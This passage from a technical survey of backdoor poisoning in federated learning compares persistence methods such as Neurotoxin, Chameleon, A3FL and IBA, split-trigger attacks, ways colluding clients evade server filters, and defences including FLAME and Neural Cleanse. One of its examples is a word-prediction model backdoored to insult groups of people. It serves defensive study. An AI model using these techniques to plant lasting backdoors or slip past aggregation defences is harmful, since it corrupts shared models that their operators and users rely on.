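A split trigger would need at least two colluding parties, each marking its own features. If they marked the same records, single training examples would contain the full trigger, and the model would learn from it directly. They could instead mark different records, so that the full trigger appeared only at test time, as in DBA. Colluding parties could easily do either, because the parties already have to match up their records to train together.

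## Why backdoors fade and what makes them last

Backdoors fade through catastrophic forgetting. After the last malicious update, nothing reinforces the backdoor, and training on the ordinary task keeps changing the weights that encode it.

### How honest training overwrites a backdoor

*Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) explains fading with the example of an attacker who changes a single weight. Any later update from an honest client may push the weight back, so the chance that the change survives falls with every round. That chance falls slowly if honest clients seldom update the weight.

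Suppose a backdoor depends on two weights, one that honest training changes a lot and one that it changes little. The attacker adds 0.50 to each. Each round, honest training removes 20% of what remains of the attacker's change to the first weight, but only 1% of what remains of the change to the second.

| Honest rounds since the attack | Change left in the busy weight | Change left in the quiet weight |
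|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 50 | 0.00 | 0.30 |

If the backdoor works as long as the two changes add up to at least 0.40, it lasts 22 rounds. It would last 4 rounds if the whole change of 1.00 went into the busy weight, and 91 if it all went into the quiet weight. But honest clients may leave a weight alone because it has little effect on the model's predictions. If the quiet weight had half as much effect as the busy one, a backdoor placed entirely in it would last 22 rounds instead of 91, and if it had less than 0.4 times as much, the backdoor would never work.

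The server's learning rate also affects fading. Dao and colleagues found that a high rate made a full-trigger backdoor stronger during the attack but made it fade quickly afterwards, because recent updates, malicious or honest, count for more. A low rate of 0.1 slowed both the strengthening and the fading. They recommend 0.4 to 0.6 as a compromise. Two papers that use different rates can therefore report different persistence for the same attack.

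### Success during an attack and after it

A backdoor's success during an attack is a poor guide to how long it will last. Lian and colleagues showed this in runs with four attackers who each used the full trigger. Random participation spread the malicious updates over 200 rounds, while forced participation concentrated the same expected number in 20. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR), in percent, when the attack stopped and after 100 honest rounds.

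| Dataset and network | Spread over 200 rounds | Packed into 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small convolutional | 92.0 → 67.3 | 95.8 → 30.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, small convolutional | 94.4 → 79.3 | 98.5 → 43.7 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 87.0 → 53.2 | 92.0 → 32.0 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | 81.1 → 60.8 | 87.6 → 35.1 |

In all four cases, the packed attack looked stronger when it stopped but was 21 to 37 points weaker 100 rounds later. The difference was smaller on the fully connected networks. One possible reason is that during the longer attack, honest training kept removing the most fragile parts of the backdoor while the attackers could still repair it. Lian and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

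Papers on durability usually report a lifespan, the number of rounds after the attack for which the ASR stays above a threshold such as 50%. Zhang, Panda and colleagues describe the lifespan in words as ending when the ASR first drops below the threshold, but their formula uses the last round in which the ASR is above it. The two differ for a backdoor whose ASR dips and then recovers, as Bagdasaryan and colleagues' did. A lifespan also doesn't separate how high the ASR was at the start from how fast it fell.

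### Using weights that honest clients rarely move

Neurotoxin applies the idea of the quiet weight to a whole network. A small share of the weights usually accounts for most of the length of an honest update. The attacker finds the k% of weights that moved most in the previous round's global update and keeps them fixed while training on poisoned data. This adds only one line of code to an existing attack. Neurotoxin helped only when k was small, because a larger k excludes more of the weights that are useful for learning the backdoor.

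Zhang, Panda and colleagues tested it on ten text and image tasks, with a server that clipped large updates. One malicious client took part in each attacked round. In their main example, a word-prediction model trained on Reddit posts, the plain attack fell below 50% after 11 rounds and Neurotoxin after 67. The triggers were common phrases about groups of people, which the model learned to complete with an insult. Further tests on the same task gave these lifespans, in rounds:

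| Trigger and attack | Plain attack | Neurotoxin |
|---|---|---|
| Three words, 40 attacked rounds | 17 | 70 |
| The same, with noise added by the server | 13 | 41 |
| Three words, 80 attacked rounds | 78 | 123 |
| Two words, 80 attacked rounds | 54 | 93 |
| One word, 80 attacked rounds | 32 | 122 |
| Three words, 150 attacked rounds, 100 clients per round | 56 | 154 |

The experiment in the last row had 100 clients per round, and the others had ten. Among the triggers tested with 80 attacked rounds, Neurotoxin helped most with the single common word, which honest clients' text would otherwise overwrite fastest. The effect of noise also fits the explanation. Noise disturbs all weights equally, and Neurotoxin loses more from it because honest training had hardly disturbed the weights it uses.

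The table also shows how much an attacker gains just by taking part more often. The plain attack's backdoor lasted 78 rounds with 80 attacked rounds, while Neurotoxin's lasted 70 with 40. This is only a rough comparison because the two runs may have started at different points in training, but it agrees with what Lian and colleagues found for split triggers.

Dao and colleagues criticise the original evaluation for testing the backdoor on the same data the attacker trained on. The plain attack was tested the same way, so Neurotoxin may still outlast it, but the lifespans could be shorter on new inputs. They also point out that the original image tests mislabeled only one class as the target, whereas most studies try to mislabel every class as the target.

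Their own Reddit experiment shows that plain backdoors in word prediction don't always vanish within a few dozen rounds. They controlled 10% of the clients for 200 rounds, poisoned all of those clients' examples and used model replacement. Without any durability method, the ASR stayed above 95% for the 200 honest rounds that followed. With 100 clients per round, that attack would have submitted about 2,000 malicious updates, compared with 40 to 150 in the tests above. Its trigger was an unusual sentence about pasta, which honest clients would rarely write.

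### Changing how the model represents related images

*Chameleon* (Dai and Li, 2023) examines whether honest clients' images cause backdoors to fade. Dai and Li used one scaled update in round 3,000 to make a CIFAR-10 model classify cars in front of striped walls as birds, then removed certain classes from the honest clients' data.

Removing ordinary cars from those data made the backdoor last much longer, while removing birds made it fade sooner. Removing any other class made little difference. Dai and Li call the cars interferers because they look like the poisoned images but have a different label, so training on them undoes the backdoor. They call the birds facilitators because birds share the target label, and training on them helps refresh the link between the backdoor's features and that label.

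This is unusually direct evidence, because the experiment changes the suspected cause and keeps the attack the same. But it tests a backdoor with a single source class. Far more images interfere with a pixel trigger meant to work on every class, since any image from outside the target class does so.

Chameleon tries to make the poisoned images less like the interferers and more like the facilitators. The malicious client first trains the encoder, which turns an image into a list of numbers called an embedding. It uses supervised contrastive learning, which pulls together the embeddings of images with the same label and pushes apart those with different labels. The poisoned cars are labelled "bird", so their embeddings move towards those of real birds and away from those of other cars. The client then freezes the encoder and trains only the classifier, which turns embeddings into class predictions.

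The attacker needs ordinary images of both kinds to do this. In another test, Dai and Li found that filling more of each batch with poisoned images made the backdoor weaker and shorter-lived, because the model had less chance to learn how the striped-wall cars differ from other cars.

Chameleon's main evaluation used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and EMNIST, with both pixel and semantic backdoors. The attacker controlled one client in each attacked round, and the server clipped updates. Chameleon's backdoors lasted 1.2 to 4 times as long as those of earlier attacks. They also lasted in deeper networks, where the earlier backdoors faded quickly.

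Dao and colleagues later tested Chameleon and Neurotoxin on CIFAR-10 with a full trigger. In one test all the attackers had the same dataset, as in the original papers, and in the other their datasets differed. Both methods depended on the shared data. Dao and colleagues argue that attackers with different data push the model in different directions and so together change more weights, including some that honest clients also use, which makes the backdoor easier to forget.

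They add that each attacker using Neurotoxin avoids a different set of weights. That would be true if attackers chose the weights using their own data, but in the algorithm in Zhang, Panda and colleagues' paper, the choice depends on the previous global update, which is the same for every attacker in a round. The requirement for shared data may not be much of an obstacle anyway, because colluding clients could copy one another's images.

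It could matter more for a split trigger, because DBA's attackers train on different patterns and their updates might diverge even if their images are identical. Dao and colleagues tested the durability methods only with a full trigger, which leaves this question open.

### Optimising the trigger for a changing model

Neurotoxin and Chameleon keep the trigger and change how the attacker trains, whereas *A3FL* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2023) changes the trigger itself. Earlier attacks had already optimised triggers on the attacker's own model, but a trigger that works perfectly there can do much worse on the global model, which also contains other participants' updates. In one example, the CerP attack succeeded 100% of the time on the local model but much less often on the global one.

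An attacker can't know what honest clients will send next, so A3FL prepares for something worse, a server that knows the trigger and trains the model to ignore it. The attacker looks for the trigger that minimises

L(G) + λ·L(G′)

G is the current global model, and G′ is a copy that the attacker trains to classify triggered images correctly. L is low when a model assigns triggered images to the target class, and λ sets the weight given to G′. The attacker alternates between adjusting the trigger for several steps, so that both models assign triggered images to the target class, and training G′ a little further to resist the new trigger. It then poisons its data with the final trigger and trains its local model as usual.

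Zhang, Jia and colleagues compared A3FL with four attacks, including DBA and Neurotoxin. They report that A3FL was up to ten times as effective under the defences they tested and significantly more durable. They used a ResNet-18 model and the CIFAR-10, Tiny-ImageNet and FEMNIST datasets, with ten of 100 clients taking part in each round.

*IBA* (Nguyen et al., 2023) also optimises the trigger. According to Dao and colleagues, it trains a separate network to generate the trigger, guided by the current global model. Nguyen et al. tested the attack on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet and report that its backdoor lasted longer than those of other attacks.

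The *BackFed* test that compared full and split triggers also included A3FL and IBA. Training continued for 300 honest rounds after the attack. The table shows results under plain averaging. ASR is averaged over the last 30 rounds of the attack, and lifespan is measured at the 50% threshold.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 ASR | CIFAR-10 lifespan | FEMNIST ASR | FEMNIST lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full trigger | 58.2% | 263 | 65.2% | 48 |
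| Split trigger (DBA) | 37.8% | 0 | 0.2% | 0 |
| Edge-case | 46.6% | 0 | 91.6% | 198 |
| A3FL | 96.9% | 299 | 60.1% | 40 |
| IBA | 100.0% | 299 | 97.6% | 299 |

A lifespan of 299 means that the backdoor still worked more than 50% of the time when the experiment ended. IBA reached 299 on both datasets. A3FL reached it only on CIFAR-10, and on FEMNIST it faded slightly sooner than an ordinary fixed patch. Dao and colleagues think that FEMNIST's small greyscale images leave too little room to optimise a trigger.

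DBA's lifespan is zero because its split trigger never reached 50%, so the result doesn't show how quickly the backdoor would have faded from a higher starting point. The edge-case attack peaked at 50.5% on CIFAR-10, just above that threshold. Dao and colleagues still judge edge-case backdoors more persistent than fixed patterns in general. The FEMNIST result supports this, but the CIFAR-10 lifespans do not.

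The long lifespans of the optimised triggers are also hard to interpret. Dao and colleagues found that such a trigger could fool the model on up to 60% of CIFAR-10 test images before the attacker had poisoned anything. As with MT-FBA's triggers, that part of the success doesn't come from a backdoor. A trigger that starts at 60% could stay above a 50% threshold indefinitely with no backdoor in the model. IBA and A3FL rose well above 60% on CIFAR-10, so poisoning did raise their success rates, but the lifespans don't show how long that increase lasted.

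Dao and colleagues also found an error in A3FL's published code, which let the trigger's pixels take values that no real image could contain. Correcting it weakened the attack significantly. IBA's clients keep training the trigger generator until it works well enough locally, which could make them miss a server's deadline.

### What the distributed attack contributed

None of these four methods was developed from trigger splitting. Zhang, Panda and colleagues cite DBA only as an example of an attack with a trigger, and compare Neurotoxin with other attacks. Dai and Li describe DBA as earlier work. The A3FL and IBA papers do use DBA as a baseline. According to Lian and colleagues' audit, the A3FL experiments ran DBA with between one and 20 randomly selected attackers among 100 clients, while the IBA experiments forced four attackers to take part every ten rounds.

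When several clients use A3FL or IBA, one attacker produces a trigger and shares it with the others, so they all reinforce the same pattern instead of splitting the trigger between them. CoBA, another attack by colluding clients, also optimises one common trigger. Lian and colleagues report that its ASR stayed above 60% through 100 honest rounds, with the attacker controlling 20% of clients.

The DBA paper's experiments on trigger placement are closer to the later work on durability. Xie and colleagues placed triggers in image corners and unimportant loan features, which honest training seldom relies on, much as Neurotoxin targets weights that honest training seldom changes. But this approach applies to any trigger, whether or not the attacker splits it.

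Other researchers kept the split trigger and tried to make the backdoor last longer. FCBA and SATA give clients overlapping or associated pieces of the trigger. PBA, which Yang, Wu and colleagues published in 2026, combines the two approaches by distributing generated triggers among clients. Lian and colleagues list PBA among the attacks that address fading, but it isn't one of the nineteen studies they examined in detail, and they give no results for it.

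Only seven of the nineteen studies continue training with honest clients alone after the attack, and the stated lengths range from 30 to 120 rounds. Lian and colleagues found that none of the nineteen compared its attack with Neurotoxin, Chameleon or IBA on a matched schedule. A distributed attack that outlasts DBA may therefore still fade sooner than a single-client attack with a better training method. *BackFed* tests a split trigger and IBA on the same schedule, but its split trigger was too weak for fading to be measured.

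In a small comparison, Lian and colleagues gave their single attacker a version of Neurotoxin that avoided the 5% of weights that had moved most in the previous global update. On CIFAR-10, it did worse than the plain single attacker by 8.3 points on ResNet-18 and 7.3 on VGG-11 at the end of the attack, and by 3.8 and 4.8 points after 100 honest rounds. Although the gap narrowed, the adapted Neurotoxin did not fade more slowly on ResNet-18, where it kept about 31% of its initial success rate, compared with about 33% for the plain attacker.

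They warn that their version may be weaker than the original. One reason they give is that it estimates honest clients' behaviour from the previous global update rather than from clean data, but the algorithm in the Neurotoxin paper does the same. The attack schedules may matter more, since the original attacker took part in at least 40 rounds and theirs could expect to be selected about 20 times in 200 rounds. Their attacker also had to teach the model a pixel pattern, whereas in the original image tests the attacker mislabeled ordinary or rare pictures.

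After the honest rounds on CIFAR-10, four attackers with pieces of the trigger were 25 to 30 points ahead of the adapted Neurotoxin, and four with the full trigger were 40 to 42 points ahead. However, Neurotoxin again had only one attacker. A fairer test would have all four attackers use Neurotoxin, once with the full trigger and once with the pieces.

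## Hiding malicious updates from the server

Xie and colleagues also claimed that splitting a trigger makes an attack harder to detect. A client that plants one piece of the trigger should change its model less than a client that plants the whole trigger, so its update should stand out less when the server compares it with the others. Whether it does depends on what the server compares, such as the updates' distances, directions or signs.

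### What each filter measures

Krum treats each update as a point in a space with one dimension per weight, and scores it by adding up the squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, where n is the number of updates and f is the maximum number of attackers expected. Krum keeps only the update with the lowest score, while Multi-Krum averages several of the lowest-scoring ones. Bulyan uses Krum repeatedly to choose a group of updates, then, for each weight, averages only the values near the group's median. This also limits the influence of an update that is close to the others overall but extreme in a few weights.

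RFA, the method of Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui (2019), in *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, keeps every client's contribution but replaces the average with the geometric median. This is the point z that minimises

Σ α_k ‖z − w_k‖

where w_k is the model that client k submits and α_k is the client's share of the total. The ordinary average minimises the squared distances instead, so one very distant model can drag it a long way.

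Suppose a model has only two weights and four clients have equal shares. Three honest clients submit (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and an attacker submits (10, 10). The average is (2.75, 2.75), far from all the honest models. The geometric median is (0.5, 0.5), halfway between two of them. If the attacker submits (100, 100) instead, the average moves to (25.25, 25.25) and the geometric median stays at (0.5, 0.5).

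The server finds the geometric median by repeated weighted averaging. At each step, a client's weight is proportional to its share divided by its distance from the current estimate (*FedSECA*, 2024). In the example, the attacker at (10, 10) ends up with 1.7% of the weight and each honest client with 32.8%. An attacker at (2, 2) would get 10%, but the median would still be (0.5, 0.5), because the larger weight applies to a shorter distance. The strength of each model's pull on the median depends on its share, not its distance.

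FoolsGold, by Fung and colleagues, adds up everything each client has sent so far and gives a lower learning rate to clients whose totals point the same way. Two clients with identical totals both get a rate of zero. The method doesn't need an honest majority, but the server must be able to recognise clients from one round to the next, and honest clients must differ from one another more than attackers do. Ozdayi, Kantarcioglu and Gel (2021), in *Defending against Backdoors in Federated Learning with Robust Learning Rate*, found that FoolsGold can end up giving every client nearly the same rate. An ordinary full-trigger backdoor then succeeded 100% of the time on Fashion-MNIST, and 98.5% of the time on handwritten digits divided by writer.

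*FLAME* (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2021) combines three steps. The server first measures the angle between every pair of updates, looks for a cluster containing more than half of the clients, and discards everything outside it. Scaling an update doesn't change its angle, so the server next shortens any remaining update longer than the median. Finally, it adds random noise in proportion to that median length. The clustering only has to remove the most damaging updates, since the noise is meant to blur whatever gets through. The proof that enough noise removes a backdoor covers only linear models, and the paper relies on experiments for neural networks.

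In FLTrust (2021), the server trains on a small clean dataset of its own and uses the resulting update as a reference. It gives more weight to clients whose updates point in a similar direction, and rescales all updates to the reference's length. The method doesn't need a majority of clients to be honest, but the server has to obtain clean data that represent the task.

The robust learning rate of Ozdayi and colleagues uses only the signs of the clients' updates. For each weight, the server counts how many updates would raise it and how many would lower it. If the difference is below a threshold, the server moves the weight in the opposite direction to the average update. The method assumes that honest clients broadly agree on the weights that matter for the ordinary task, while only attackers push consistently on those that matter for the backdoor.

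The threshold has to be well above the number of attackers. Suppose there are ten clients, the threshold is 4, and honest clients disagree about which way to move a weight. With one attacker, the vote might be five to five, and the server reverses the change. With four attackers and the six honest clients split evenly, the vote is seven to three. That margin of four meets the threshold, so the server moves the weight in the attackers' direction.

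### DBA against RFA and FoolsGold

Xie and colleagues tested RFA and FoolsGold with the multi-shot schedule, in which all four attackers join every round with unscaled updates. They left out the single-shot schedule because scaling makes its updates easier to detect. The best evidence that DBA's backdoor persists therefore comes from a different version of the attack than the evidence that DBA is stealthy.

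Under RFA, DBA's attack success rate was much higher than the single attacker's on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and it rose faster. On Tiny-ImageNet, the single attacker failed for at least 80 rounds while DBA succeeded. On LOAN, both attacks worked, but the single attacker took more than 20 rounds longer. Under FoolsGold, DBA also did better on the three image datasets. In round 30 on MNIST, its attack success rate was 91.55%, compared with 2.91% for the single attacker.

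To explain these results, Xie and colleagues measured how far each malicious update was from the geometric median and how much weight FoolsGold gave it:

| Dataset | RFA distance, each DBA attacker | RFA distance, single attacker | FoolsGold weight, each DBA attacker | FoolsGold weight, DBA total | FoolsGold weight, single attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOAN | 0.71–0.75 | 0.81 | 0.31–0.57 | 1.18 | 0.98 |
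| MNIST | 1.03–1.48 | 2.57 | 0.99–1.00 | 3.98 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | 148–175 | 196 | 0.26–0.87 | 1.82 | 0.79 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 43–397 | 431 | 0.26–0.88 | 2.35 | 0.99 |

The distances are smaller for DBA on every dataset, which is the main support for the claim that trigger pieces are stealthier. But on LOAN and MNIST the differences are within the spread the paper reports for each figure. On MNIST, the single attacker's distance is 2.57 with a spread of 1.32, and the most distant DBA attacker's is 1.48 with a spread of 1.05. The paper gives no distances for honest clients, so the table doesn't show whether either kind of attacker looked normal.

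The number of attackers also affects the measured distances. The median includes the malicious models, so four attackers pull it towards themselves and end up closer to it than a single attacker would, even if each changes its model by the same amount.

A shorter distance would not be enough to explain DBA's success either. Xie and colleagues point to the higher weight that closer updates receive, but in a geometric median the shorter distance offsets the higher weight, as in the example of (10, 10) and (2, 2). Four attackers among ten clients, however, pull the median four times as hard as one. In the guarantee that Pillutla and colleagues prove for RFA, the bound on how much worse the model can get is proportional to 1/(1 − 2θ)², where θ is the attackers' share of the total. If all clients have equal shares, that factor is about 1.6 for one attacker in ten and 25 for four, so the guarantee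 was 16 times weaker against DBA.

By the measure of FoolsGold weights, individual DBA attackers were also easier to detect than the single attacker. Xie and colleagues explain that FoolsGold gives DBA's attackers lower individual weights because they share a target class, but that DBA is still more effective because the weights of several attackers can add up to more than the single attacker's. On average, a DBA attacker had a weight of 0.46 on CIFAR-10, 0.59 on Tiny-ImageNet and 0.39 on LOAN, each well below the single attacker's.

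On MNIST, FoolsGold penalised no clients. It gave the single attacker and each of the four attackers a weight of about 1.00, so the totals of 1.00 and 3.98 differ only because one case had one attacker and the other had four. The single attacker's 2.91% therefore did not result from FoolsGold recognising its updates. Dilution among nine honest updates is a more likely cause.

A single attacker is an odd comparison for FoolsGold, which looks for groups of similar clients. Four attackers who all trained on the full trigger would probably send more similar updates than four who trained on different pieces, so FoolsGold might penalise them more heavily. If splitting the trigger hides attackers from any of these filters, FoolsGold is the most likely one, but the DBA paper doesn't compare these two groups.

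On CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, DBA got past both filters more easily when the clients' data differed more, because honest updates then varied more and a malicious one stood out less. With plain averaging, how much the clients' data differed had little effect on the attack.

### DBA against Multi-Krum and Bulyan

RFA and FoolsGold reduce the influence of unusual updates, while Multi-Krum and Bulyan can exclude them completely. Xie and colleagues tested both in an appendix, with mixed results:

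| Filter | DBA more effective | Neither attack worked well |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | CIFAR-10, Tiny-ImageNet | LOAN, MNIST |
| Bulyan | CIFAR-10 | LOAN, MNIST, Tiny-ImageNet |

The single attacker failed completely on all four datasets under both filters. Xie and colleagues suggest that LOAN and MNIST are simple tasks on which honest clients quickly agree, so a malicious update is hard to hide. They also note that neither attack was designed to evade these filters.

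The number of attackers again differed. In the image experiments under Multi-Krum, four of the 12 clients in each round were malicious with DBA, compared with one for the single-attacker version. With f set to 4, Krum scores each update by its distance to its six nearest neighbours. Up to three of a DBA attacker's six neighbours can be fellow attackers, which improves its score when their updates are alike, while the single attacker has only honest neighbours. Four clients using the full trigger would also have this advantage, perhaps to a greater degree, since their updates should be more alike.

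### Filters tested with equal numbers of attackers

Lian and colleagues ran several filters in their paired experiment, where the same four clients use either the full trigger or pieces of it. These results are from the end of the attack on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, under random participation. The figures in brackets are the share of malicious updates the server accepted.

| Filter | Four attackers, full trigger | Four attackers, one piece each | Four attackers, two overlapping pieces each |
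|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 9.4% (5.2%) | 3.0% (3.6%) | 3.5% (3.4%) |
| FLAME | 27.7% (21.8%) | 8.8% (16.6%) | 17.8% (17.3%) |
| FLTrust | 20.6% (63.5%) | 6.6% (58.2%) | 9.6% (64.0%) |

Without a filter, the full trigger and the single pieces both reached about 87% attack success. With a filter, attackers using single pieces did worse in every case than attackers using the full trigger, and the server accepted fewer of their updates. Norm clipping with a little noise, which accepts every update in a reduced form, stopped neither attack (71.5% success for the full trigger and 60.7% for the pieces).

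Filtering seems to hurt a split trigger more than a full one. Four attackers submit about 80 updates on average over the 200 rounds. When each attacker had one piece of the trigger, Multi-Krum accepted 3.6% of their updates, or about three of the 80, which is too few to include all four pieces. When the attackers have the full trigger, every accepted update reinforces the whole backdoor.

An accepted update doesn't necessarily have full influence on the model. FLTrust accepted more than half of the malicious updates but could still give them little weight. The attack success rate was lower under FLTrust than under FLAME, even though FLAME accepted far fewer malicious updates. FLTrust also left the model more accurate on clean images, at 86.5% compared with 81.5% under FLAME.

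On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the same three filters kept every attack below 3%. FLAME accepted a slightly larger share of updates from attackers with single pieces than from those with the full trigger, 23.1% against 19.6% on MNIST and 21.9% against 19.1% on Fashion-MNIST. On Fashion-MNIST, Multi-Krum and FLTrust also accepted more updates from attackers with single pieces, but by less than one percentage point. Pieces may be slightly harder to spot, but the differences could also reflect how briefly the attackers trained. They made just two passes over their data, and at that setting the pieces often failed to produce a backdoor even without a defence. An update that contains little of the backdoor would look more like an honest one.

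These runs leave DBA's own claim partly untested. Lian and colleagues did not run RFA or FoolsGold, the two filters used in the published evidence of stealth. They also didn't test any filter against the corner layout, in which the split trigger had been stronger than the full one. They sampled the attackers at random, so most attacked rounds contained only one. It is easier to filter out one malicious update in ten than the four in DBA's multi-shot tests, where the attackers' updates can resemble one another and shift the median.

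Ozdayi and colleagues ran a similar test of the robust learning rate, though they didn't present it as one. On CIFAR-10, a plus-shaped trigger made the model classify dogs as horses. In the distributed version, four of 40 clients each had part of the plus. The full-trigger attack appears to have used four clients too, according to Lian and colleagues' audit. Without a defence, the full trigger succeeded 88.6% of the time and the split one 61.7%. The robust learning rate reduced these rates to 9.0% and 8.5%, not far above the 6% to 7% for unattacked models.

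The defence lowered clean accuracy from 79.4% to 77.5% in the full-trigger experiment and from 76.6% to 71.8% in the distributed one. The two experiments may have differed in other settings, since their unattacked models differed in accuracy by 2.4 points. Even so, the results show no evidence that splitting the trigger helped the attackers, with or without the defence.

Nguyen and colleagues expected DBA to be conspicuous, citing it as an attack whose updates form a large angle with honest ones because attackers poison much of their data or train for many passes. DBA's attackers do train for more passes than honest clients, and splitting the trigger doesn't change that. FLAME's evaluation included DBA, but Lian and colleagues found that it omits how many clients ran the attack and whether they joined every round.

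### Coordinating updates instead of triggers

If the server evaluates updates, attackers can hide more directly by changing the updates themselves. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had already done this for a single client with constrain-and-scale. Several later attacks apply the idea to a group of clients, and most of them drop the split trigger or make it optional. Unless otherwise stated, the details below come from Lian and colleagues.

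CerP (2023) and its extended version, CoBA (2025), use one common trigger, which the attackers optimise together with their local models. One penalty keeps these models from drifting too far from the global model, which weakens the distance signal that Krum uses. Another keeps them from becoming too similar to each other, which weakens the similarity signal that FoolsGold uses. The CoBA experiments covered 15 defences. By default, the attacker controlled 20% of clients, and the server selected ten of 100 clients per round. That is five times DBA's share of attackers, so part of the attack's strength may again come from having more attackers.

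Cooperative DBA (2022) keeps the split trigger and coordinates the attackers to evade FLAME. They jointly adjust the direction and length of their updates, the two properties FLAME checks. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, this reduced detection while the backdoor still reached a high success rate. However, all four attackers were among the ten clients in every round, and the experiments included no honest training after the attack. The results show that a coordinated group can get past FLAME when all its members are always present, but not how the method would perform if the server selected the attackers one at a time.

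In a collusive attack on connected devices (the Internet of Things), published in 2024, the attackers make each of their updates shorter while keeping the sum the same. A server that checks updates individually therefore clips less, and the average still contains the same backdoor. The researchers tested the attack against norm clipping with noise, the geometric median and the robust learning rate. Their tests included a version with a split trigger on CIFAR-10.

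That attack requires a coordinator to exchange information with the attackers in every round, and the sum is preserved only if all the necessary updates reach the server together. In the main experiment, 20% of clients were malicious and every client took part in each round. The researchers also tested participation as low as 30%. The attack would be much harder to carry out in a phone network that selects a tiny fraction of its users.

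CollaPois, the attack in *A Client-level Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning*, needs less communication. The attackers share one backdoored model in advance, and each of them steers the global model towards it. Their updates therefore reinforce one another, while honest updates scatter when the clients' data differ. The attackers also vary their updates and limit their length to match honest ones in angle, variance and size. Statistical tests showed no significant difference between the two groups, and a common outlier rule would have flagged a malicious update only 3.5% of the time.

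With 1% of clients compromised, CollaPois reached attack success rates of up to 89.0% against a defence based on differential privacy and 91.6% against norm clipping. Krum and the robust learning rate were more effective, but Krum reduced clean accuracy by an average of 24.9% and the robust learning rate by 61.5%. Ozdayi and colleagues had measured a much smaller loss from the robust learning rate, 3.7 percentage points, on handwritten digits divided by writer. The CollaPois experiments included much more uneven data, and when honest clients push a weight in different directions, the server reverses their changes along with the attackers'.

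The CollaPois study also measured success separately for each honest client, which matters because some of the systems it tested adapt the global model to each client. On FEMNIST, the attack success rate was 98.5% for the most affected 1% of honest clients and 31.6% for the least affected half. Clients whose data resembled the attackers' were more vulnerable. An average can therefore hide a serious backdoor in a few clients' models, although the 98.5% figure is high partly because those clients were selected for being the most affected.

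None of the four defences in those tests compares the directions of clients' updates over many rounds, as FoolsGold does. CollaPois's attackers all keep pulling towards the same model, so their accumulated updates might be similar enough for FoolsGold to detect. Running CollaPois against FoolsGold would test its stealth more rigorously than checking whether each update looks normal by itself.

A single client can also hide a malicious update. Lian and colleagues list 3DFed and F3BA (both 2023) as single-client counterparts of these attacks, since they too try to keep a malicious update from looking abnormal to a server that checks each one. To show that coordination helps attackers get past a filter, a study should therefore compare the group with a single-client attack of this kind, using the same number of malicious updates for both. The F3BA experiments compared F3BA with DBA, which had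 four attackers among 20 clients, but they didn't include a full-trigger version of DBA with the same four attackers.

### When the server sees only the sum

Nearly all of these filters assume that the server can read each client's update. Secure aggregation, the masking protocol of Bonawitz and colleagues, gives the server only the sum of the updates. The server then can't calculate the distances between updates for Krum and Bulyan, the angles between them for FLAME, or their agreement with a trusted update for FLTrust. It also can't build the update histories that FoolsGold uses.

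RFA is an exception, because Pillutla and colleagues designed it to work with secure aggregation. The server sends clients its current estimate of the median, each client calculates its own distance from that estimate and its own weight, and the protocol reveals only the weighted average. A few repetitions are enough, but they require three times as much communication as ordinary averaging.

This version relies on clients to calculate their weights honestly. Pillutla and colleagues let attackers submit any model but assume that attackers still follow the aggregation procedure afterwards. They state that no method built only from secure averages can withstand clients that cheat during aggregation. The usual threat model for backdoors gives the attacker full control of its clients, so an attacker could report a false weight.

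The server could in principle compute the robust learning rate from two sums, one of the updates and one of their signs. This version would have the same weakness, since a malicious client could send signs that don't match its update.

Another option is to run the filter on protected data. Nguyen and colleagues developed a version of FLAME that uses secure multi-party computation, in which several parties calculate a result together without revealing their inputs. Pillutla and colleagues note that such methods are most efficient for simple operations like weighted averages, and comparing every pair of updates is much more complicated.

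Without such a system, an operator has to choose between hiding users' updates and inspecting them for attacks. If the server sees only the sum of the updates, attackers have no reason to change the direction or length of individual updates to avoid a filter, so a single client can send the whole scaled backdoor.

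## Finding, removing and certifying against split triggers

Secure aggregation hides individual updates, but the server still has the global model they produce. A defender can search that model for a backdoor and try to remove it without knowing which clients planted it.

### Searching for the trigger

*Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, treats a backdoor as a shortcut to the target class. Making a clean model classify every image as a bird usually requires changing a large part of each image, but if the model has a backdoor with "bird" as its target, changing a few pixels is enough. The defender doesn't know the target, so the method tests every class in turn.

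For each class t, the defender uses a set of clean images x to find the mask m and pattern Δ that minimise

L(t, f(x′)) + λ·|m|, where x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ

Δ gives the colour of each pixel in the pattern, and m sets how far that colour replaces the original, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). The first term is low when the model f assigns the altered images to class t. The second penalises large patterns, since |m| is the sum of the mask over all pixels. Wang and colleagues adjust λ during the search so that the pattern works on more than 99% of the images.

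The defender then checks whether one class has a much smaller pattern than the others. Suppose the patterns for ten classes have sizes 12, 60, 64, 70, 72, 75, 78, 80, 85 and 90. Their median is 73.5, and the median distance from it is 8. Multiplying 8 by 1.4826, a standard correction for normally distributed data, gives 11.9. The smallest pattern is 61.5 below the median, so its score is 61.5/11.9 = 5.2. No other pattern scores above 1.4. The method flags small patterns with scores above 2.

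All six backdoored models in the original tests scored above 3, and their clean counterparts scored below 2. On MNIST, the search reduced the attacker's 16-pixel white square to a 12-pixel pattern in the same place. But in a face-recognition model with 1,283 classes, it also flagged 23 that had no backdoor.

To remove the backdoor, the defender adds the recovered pattern to some clean images, keeps their correct labels and trains the model on them. Wang and colleagues usually used 10% of the training data, put the pattern on a fifth of those images and trained for one pass. The ASR fell from at least 97% to at most 6.7% in all six models, and clean accuracy fell by at most 3.6 percentage points. Training on clean images alone, without the pattern, left the ASR above 93% in four of the six models.

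### What the search finds when there are several pieces

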